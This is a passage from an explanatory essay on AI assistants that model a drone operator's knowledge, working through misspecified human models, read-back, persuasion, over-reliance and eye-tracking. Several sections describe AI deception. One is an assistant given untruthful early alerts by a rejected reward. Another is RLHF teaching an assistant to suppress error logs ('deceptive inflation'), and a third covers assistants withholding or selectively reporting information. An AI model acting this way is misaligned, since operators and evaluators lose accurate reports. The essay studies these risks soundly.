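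## What happens when the model of the person is wrong, or is used to steer them?

A short alert is a bet that the operator will fill in the rest correctly. Suppose the time it saves is worth 2 units and a misreading costs 10. If q is the chance of a misreading, the short alert gains

2 − 10 × q

compared with a full alert that the operator is certain to understand. It therefore pays only if q is below 0.2.

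An assistant that estimates a 0.9 chance that the operator will understand the short alert calculates an expected gain of 2 − 1 = 1 unit, so it uses that alert. If the true chance is 0.3, the average result is 2 − 7 = −5. An assistant that makes the opposite mistake, estimating 0.3 when the true chance is 0.9, gives the full alert and forgoes a gain of only 1. With these numbers, an assistant that treats every operator as well informed does more harm than good if more than one in six are not, because five gains of 1 are needed to offset one loss of 5.

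A human model is misspecified when it is wrong about the person in a way that affects what the machine does. The 2026 study with 114 people provides little evidence about such models because it was designed so that the planner's estimate was correct. Das and colleagues suggest studying misspecified models next by varying the estimate's accuracy and, separately, the assistant's confidence in it. A simple version would take the alerts that the planner chose for well-briefed listeners and play them to people whose briefing left out the problems those alerts were about.

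### How far can a wrong model mislead a machine?

Much of the research concerns machines that infer goals from behaviour. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) looked at what happens when a robot misjudges whether someone is trying to teach it.

In one example, a person shows a robot a route, and the robot, which knows that the pavement is allowed, has to work out whether the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, someone who just wants to reach the goal will use it half the time, while someone who wants to teach the robot will always use it, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is forbidden and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just walking, that probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 67%. If it assumes that the person is teaching, the probability rises to 100%, which is far too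 high if the person just happened to take the pavement.

An alerting assistant could misread an operator's silence in the same way. If its model is built on the assumption that a confused operator would always ask, it will treat silence as proof of understanding, although the operator may just be busy.

Milli and Dragan call people "literal" if they pursue the goal without trying to teach the robot, and call a robot "literal" if it assumes people are literal. They proved that, in any task where person and robot share the same payoff, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher but works with a literal person. Teaching is meant to help the literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person. With a literal person, the literal robot has the correct model, so it does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher.

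They then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids with coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points per tile. Some participants earned points only from the grid, while others also earned points for what a learner would pick up from watching them. A robot had to infer which colours were safe.

As the proof predicts, the worse mistake was for the robot to expect a teacher when the person was literal. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. The teaching model described only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected a teacher fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture accounted for only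 about ten percentage points, too few to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

A model that predicts people's behaviour better doesn't necessarily lead to better inferences about them. When Milli and Dragan gave a robot a model that fitted the would-be teachers much better, the robot's inferences did not improve. They also constructed an example in which the better predictor is worse at inference, which can be restated in terms of alerts. Suppose nine operators hear a vague alert. Of the six who know which drone it means, four act and two do nothing. Of the three who don't know, two ask and one does nothing. A model with exactly these frequencies, but a prior that half of all operators know, gives an operator who does nothing a 50% chance of knowing. The correct figure is 67%. A less accurate model, in which two thirds of those who know do nothing,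 gives the correct figure because its error cancels out the error in the prior. A designer who checks only how well a model predicts operators' actions could therefore choose the one that is worse at estimating what they know.

### Do small errors stay small?

No model of a person will be perfect, and in the worst case a small error in the model can make the machine badly wrong about the person's goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* by constructing a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except in the actions the machine has observed.

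Such a person is very contrived. Under a more natural assumption, Hong and colleagues proved that

average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between model and person.

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each action differ from the person's, and c is larger when behaviour points more clearly to one goal. If c is 0.5, the error can be at most four times the divergence, so halving the divergence halves the limit. The assumption roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which the assumption fails, and warn that anyone who relies on the limit in such a case could get a terrible estimate without knowing it.

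Their experiments were more reassuring. In simulations of people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over where they moved, smaller errors in the model went with smaller errors in the inferred goal. They also recorded ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the machine's model from a near-perfect pilot to one that flew like these players, its estimate of where they were trying to land kept improving. But the researchers pooled the data from all ten players into one model, so the test doesn't show how well a model of the average person works for an unusual person.

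The wrong kind of model is a bigger problem. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person who looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. A robot that assumes the person has normal foresight concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In the paper's simulations, the robot's inferences were much worse when it ignored people's irrationality than when it modelled that irrationality correctly.

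The alert example has the same pattern. If the assistant estimates a 0.85 chance that the operator will understand, when the true chance is 0.75, the short alert loses only 0.5 units on average. The loss of 5 units comes from a mistaken premise, for instance that the operator attended a briefing they missed. Designers should probably worry less about small errors in the estimate and more about mistaken premises.

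*More Than Irrational* (2025) argues that much seemingly irrational behaviour is a sensible response to false or missing memories, and proposes that an assistant should track what a person believes and estimate how much they can remember. A correct model can also become wrong because people change their behaviour in response to the machine, as Ho and Griffiths point out. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* models users who think about how their feedback will change a system. In its preliminary results, different user behaviours led to drastically different system performance. An operator might, for example, pretend not to understand short alerts to get longer ones.

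### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to give a full message whenever the assistant is unsure. This works only if the assistant averages over the possibilities instead of acting on the most likely one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the operator heard the briefing and would understand a short message with probability 0.9, and a 30% chance that they missed it and would understand with probability 0.3. The average is 0.72, so the chance of a misreading is 0.28 and the assistant should give the full message. If it considered only the more likely case, it would put that chance at 0.1 and give the short one.

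Reasonable evidence suggests that full messages are safer. In DroneWorld, people caught 97% of the problems that full alerts described, and fewer after short ones. Milli and Dragan's results also favour the less ambitious assumption about people. But full alerts take time, and an assistant that was unsure about everything would behave much like the full-report baseline, which ran out of time for late problems.

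Another remedy is read-back, in which the operator repeats what they understood, such as "drone 3's battery", and the assistant corrects any mistake. Suppose the read-back counts as a loss of 1 unit, a correction counts as a loss of 2, and the assistant catches 90% of misreadings this way. The table shows the average gain or loss compared with a full alert.

| Message | True chance of understanding 0.9 | True chance of understanding 0.3 |
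|---|---|---|
| Short alert | +1.00 | −5.00 |
| Short alert with read-back | +0.72 | −0.96 |
| Full alert | 0 | 0 |

Read-back, in which the person repeats the information they were given, slightly reduces the gain when the model is right but avoids most of the loss when it is wrong. The telephone customers in Clark and Brennan's account show that people readily repeat information back, but not how many drone alerts this would keep from failing. DroneWorld can't show this either, because its assistants did not listen for replies.

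An assistant can also learn from corrections. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that an operator is well briefed, with the same 0.9 and 0.3 chances as before. The average chance of understanding is 0.84, so it uses a short alert. If the operator misreads that alert, the probability that they are well briefed falls to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.09 / 0.16 ≈ 56%.

The average chance of understanding drops to about 0.64, and the assistant switches to full alerts after a single mistake. The evidence for this remedy is mixed. The spacecraft game suggests that a better model of people leads to better inferences, but Milli and Dragan's robot gained nothing from a better-fitting model. The assistant also has to notice the misreading, which is hard if the operator does nothing.

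Finally, the assistant can state its uncertainty, for example "battery low, probably drone 3", or explain in advance its rule for leaving things out. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that someone who knows an assistant's rule for withholding information can still form well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 80% likely happen 80% of the time. An operator who knows that the assistant doesn't repeat problems from the briefing can interpret its silence correctly. But the result assumes perfect reasoning, and an operator with several drones in trouble may not have time to reason that carefully.

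### Early warning or false alarm?

Even a correct model of someone's beliefs can serve a bad purpose. Das and colleagues found a mild case of this when they were choosing a reward for their planner. One candidate rewarded changes in belief:

reward at each step = sum, over critical readings, of (belief in the true value now − belief in it one step earlier).

In an early review of 12 trials, the assistant alerted users to readings that were only nearly critical, because this led to larger changes in belief later. Das and colleagues considered this untruthful, worried that it would undermine operators' trust, and rejected the reward that encouraged it.

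Yet Das and colleagues' final planner also gives early alerts. In scenario B, it began a full alert about drone 4's altitude two steps before the altitude became critical. They praise this as anticipation because it prepares the user to understand a brief alert later and presumably reduces alarm fatigue.

The two rewards create different incentives. Suppose a battery is at 17%, which is safe, and will fall to a critical 14% at step 3 and stay there until step 5. The operator already gives 14% a probability of 0.3. An early alert could make the operator certain that the battery is at 17%, which would reduce that probability to zero. The table does not include the time the alerts take.

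| Plan | Total reward for change | Total reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full alert at step 3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 3 |
| Early alert at step 1, then full alert at step 3 | 1 − 0 = 1.0 | 3 |

The rejected reward is higher when the AI leaves the operator less prepared, because the later correction is then larger. The final reward doesn't have this incentive. An early alert would still use up speaking time, so under the final reward it is worthwhile only if it makes the operator's beliefs more accurate once the danger has begun.

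But "drone 4 altitude is low" is false if the altitude is still safe, whichever reward led the assistant to say it. The final reward also ignores false beliefs about readings that aren't critical. To make early alerts honest, the designers would have to add forecasts to the list of messages, such as "drone 4 altitude may soon be too low". This matters more outside the simulation, where the planner doesn't know the future. If only 70% of its forecasts came true, three in ten alerts that said "is low" would be false alarms, while "may soon be too low" would be a fair description every time.

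Das and colleagues also tried giving weight to non-critical readings, to keep operators informed during quiet periods. With a small weight, vague alerts such as a beep scored well because they spread attention over every reading, even though this drew attention away from urgent problems. A larger weight worked better but gave results similar to those of the simpler reward, so they kept the simpler one. Both rejected rewards sound reasonable when described, and the researchers found the problems by looking at what the assistant did.

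### When hiding something pays

The planner's reward compares the operator's beliefs with the truth. Many AI systems learn instead from people's judgements of their work, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what such a system learns when the people judging it can see only part of what it did.

In their main example, an assistant tries to install some software and fails. If the log shows an error, the evaluator rates the result 5 points lower than if the assistant had not tried. But the assistant can suppress the error message. The evaluator then sees no mention of the installation, and can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never made an attempt. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure, and r the extra penalty for hiding one. On average, the evaluator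 marks the silent log down by h × (5 + r), so hiding the error earns a better rating than showing it whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r).

If r is 1, showing an error gets the assistant a better rating than hiding it only when the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. An evaluator who is 50% sure takes off only 3 points for the silent log, compared with 5 for the visible error. Training on these ratings therefore teaches the assistant to hide its failures, even if nobody gives it a dishonest goal.

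Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the assistant wastes resources proving that it did well. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that, when a given course of events always produces the same observations, a system that learns the wrong behaviour from such feedback must show at least one of these faults. An alerting assistant trained on helpfulness ratings could show both. It might keep quiet about a problem it had missed or, to seem attentive, give full alerts about things the operator already knew. Participants in DroneWorld rated their assistant after every scene, but the planner did not learn from the ratings.

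A model of the person's beliefs can also help prevent deception. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that took account of what the evaluator could see found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining test, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same in the log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the ratings couldn't be used to tell which the evaluator would have preferred.

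Emmons and colleagues considered an assistant that shares the user's goal, as in an assistance game. Suppose a software installation succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment that gains 1 if the software is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the user runs it only after a successful installation and gains 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns the log on, even though the log may reveal an error.

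Surprisingly, an assistant like this can still have reasons to hide things. In one example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its average value is 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose the better option more reliably when the difference is larger. Their formula gives these results:

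| What the user reads | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 73% if it is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |

The summary is slightly better, so an assistant that shares the user's goal would withhold the manual. But that advantage depends entirely on the assumed model of human error. A user who never made mistakes would get 4 either way, and the assistant would have withheld the details for no benefit.

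Emmons and colleagues found two other reasons for an assistant to withhold information. If it can't talk to the user, it might remove incompatible versions from a list of software to guide the user to one that works. It might also disguise the options in a choice to find out what the user prefers. In theory, letting the two communicate freely removes both reasons, but the researchers point out that communication takes time and people can misunderstand it. An alerting assistant has the same problem, so some withholding is unavoidable. Designers can still have the system record every alert the assistant left out, so the operator could check them after the incident.

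### Persuasion

Changing someone's opinion is very different from directing their attention to a battery, but language models are good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. Experts coached with the AI were still less persuasive than it was, but they could tie with an AI that had to reply at human speed and with messages of human length. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from supplying more information faster.

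A three-word alert can't supply much information, so these results are more relevant to an assistant that discusses decisions at length. But an assistant can steer an operator without arguing, by choosing which facts to mention.

An operator may have only the assistant and a screen to judge whether a drone is in trouble. Suppose a delivery company gives late parcels more weight than rotor faults in the assistant's reward. The operator will hear more about parcels and less about rotors. Checking the alerts for accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because every alert would be true. Operators and safety inspectors would need to see the weights and know who set them.

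### Relying on the assistant too much

People can also be misled by an assistant that nobody designed to steer them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) divides an assistant's effect into two parts:

benefit = value of its information if the person used it perfectly − loss from how the person really uses it.

If the loss is larger, the benefit is negative and the person would do better alone. One way to misuse information is correlation neglect, which means treating two reports from the same source as if they were independent. Suppose a battery sensor is right 90% of the time, and an operator who is 50% sure the battery is fine sees on the screen that it is. They should now be 90% sure, and should stay at 90% if an assistant that uses the same sensor also reports that the battery is fine. An operator who counts the assistant's report as separate evidence becomes 98.8%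 sure.

A pragmatic assistant's silence can also mean either that nothing is wrong or that the assistant estimates the operator already knows about the problem. Errors in that estimate do more harm when the operator relies on the assistant and checks less. Suppose 1,000 problems occur and the assistant wrongly leaves out 150 that it estimates the operator knows about. An operator who keeps checking the screen and finds 80% of the omitted problems misses 30, while one who has come to rely on the assistant and finds only 30% misses 105.

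Das and colleagues suggest that an assistant like theirs might reduce this risk. They attribute complacency to assistants that do the person's work, and think people might stay involved if the assistant leaves them the part they can do with what they already know. They present this as a hypothesis, which DroneWorld didn't test because every alert was truthful and the planner rarely left out a problem that participants didn't know about.

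Asking people how much they trust an assistant may not reveal over-reliance either. In DroneWorld, participants' ratings of competence and trustworthiness were more closely related to their general views of AI than to which assistant they had. Those who considered AI tools good communicators rated their assistant's competence 5.71 on average, compared with 4.95 among the others.

A better test would measure what people do when the assistant fails. The design of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) would suit this. Participants have four conversations with an assistant that is always right, right half the time or always wrong. In a fifth, it argues against whatever answer they gave at the start. A version for alerts could give people several scenes with a reliable assistant, then one in which it doesn't mention a serious problem that wasn't in the briefing.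 If people with the pragmatic planner missed that problem more often than people with no assistant, they would be relying on it too much.

### Watching the workers

An assistant may need to monitor the person closely to keep its model accurate, and Das and colleagues propose eye-tracking for this. A record of which warnings an operator failed to look at could also help a manager rank staff or blame someone after an accident. Workers may reasonably object to this even if they welcome the alerts.

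Monitoring could also make the data less useful. In the earlier eye-tracking example, a look at a battery reading raised the probability that the operator knew about the problem from 50% to 70%, because 95% of those who knew had looked, compared with only 40% of those who didn't. Suppose operators learn that the system counts their glances and start glancing at everything, so that 90% of those who don't know also look. A look would then raise the probability only from 50% to about 51% (0.475 / 0.925).

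Supporters can reply that some safety-critical work already involves monitoring. New cars in the European Union, for example, have to detect when a driver looks away from the road. They can add that the assistant only needs a current estimate, so it could delete gaze data within minutes and never pass it to an employer. But investigators may need those records to find out why the assistant withheld a warning. One compromise would be to keep the assistant's estimates and decisions for investigators but delete the gaze recordings.

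The DroneWorld planner used only a record of people's briefing to help them, so many systems may not need eye-tracking. An employer who wants to add it should first have to show that it catches enough additional problems to justify watching people's eyes all day.
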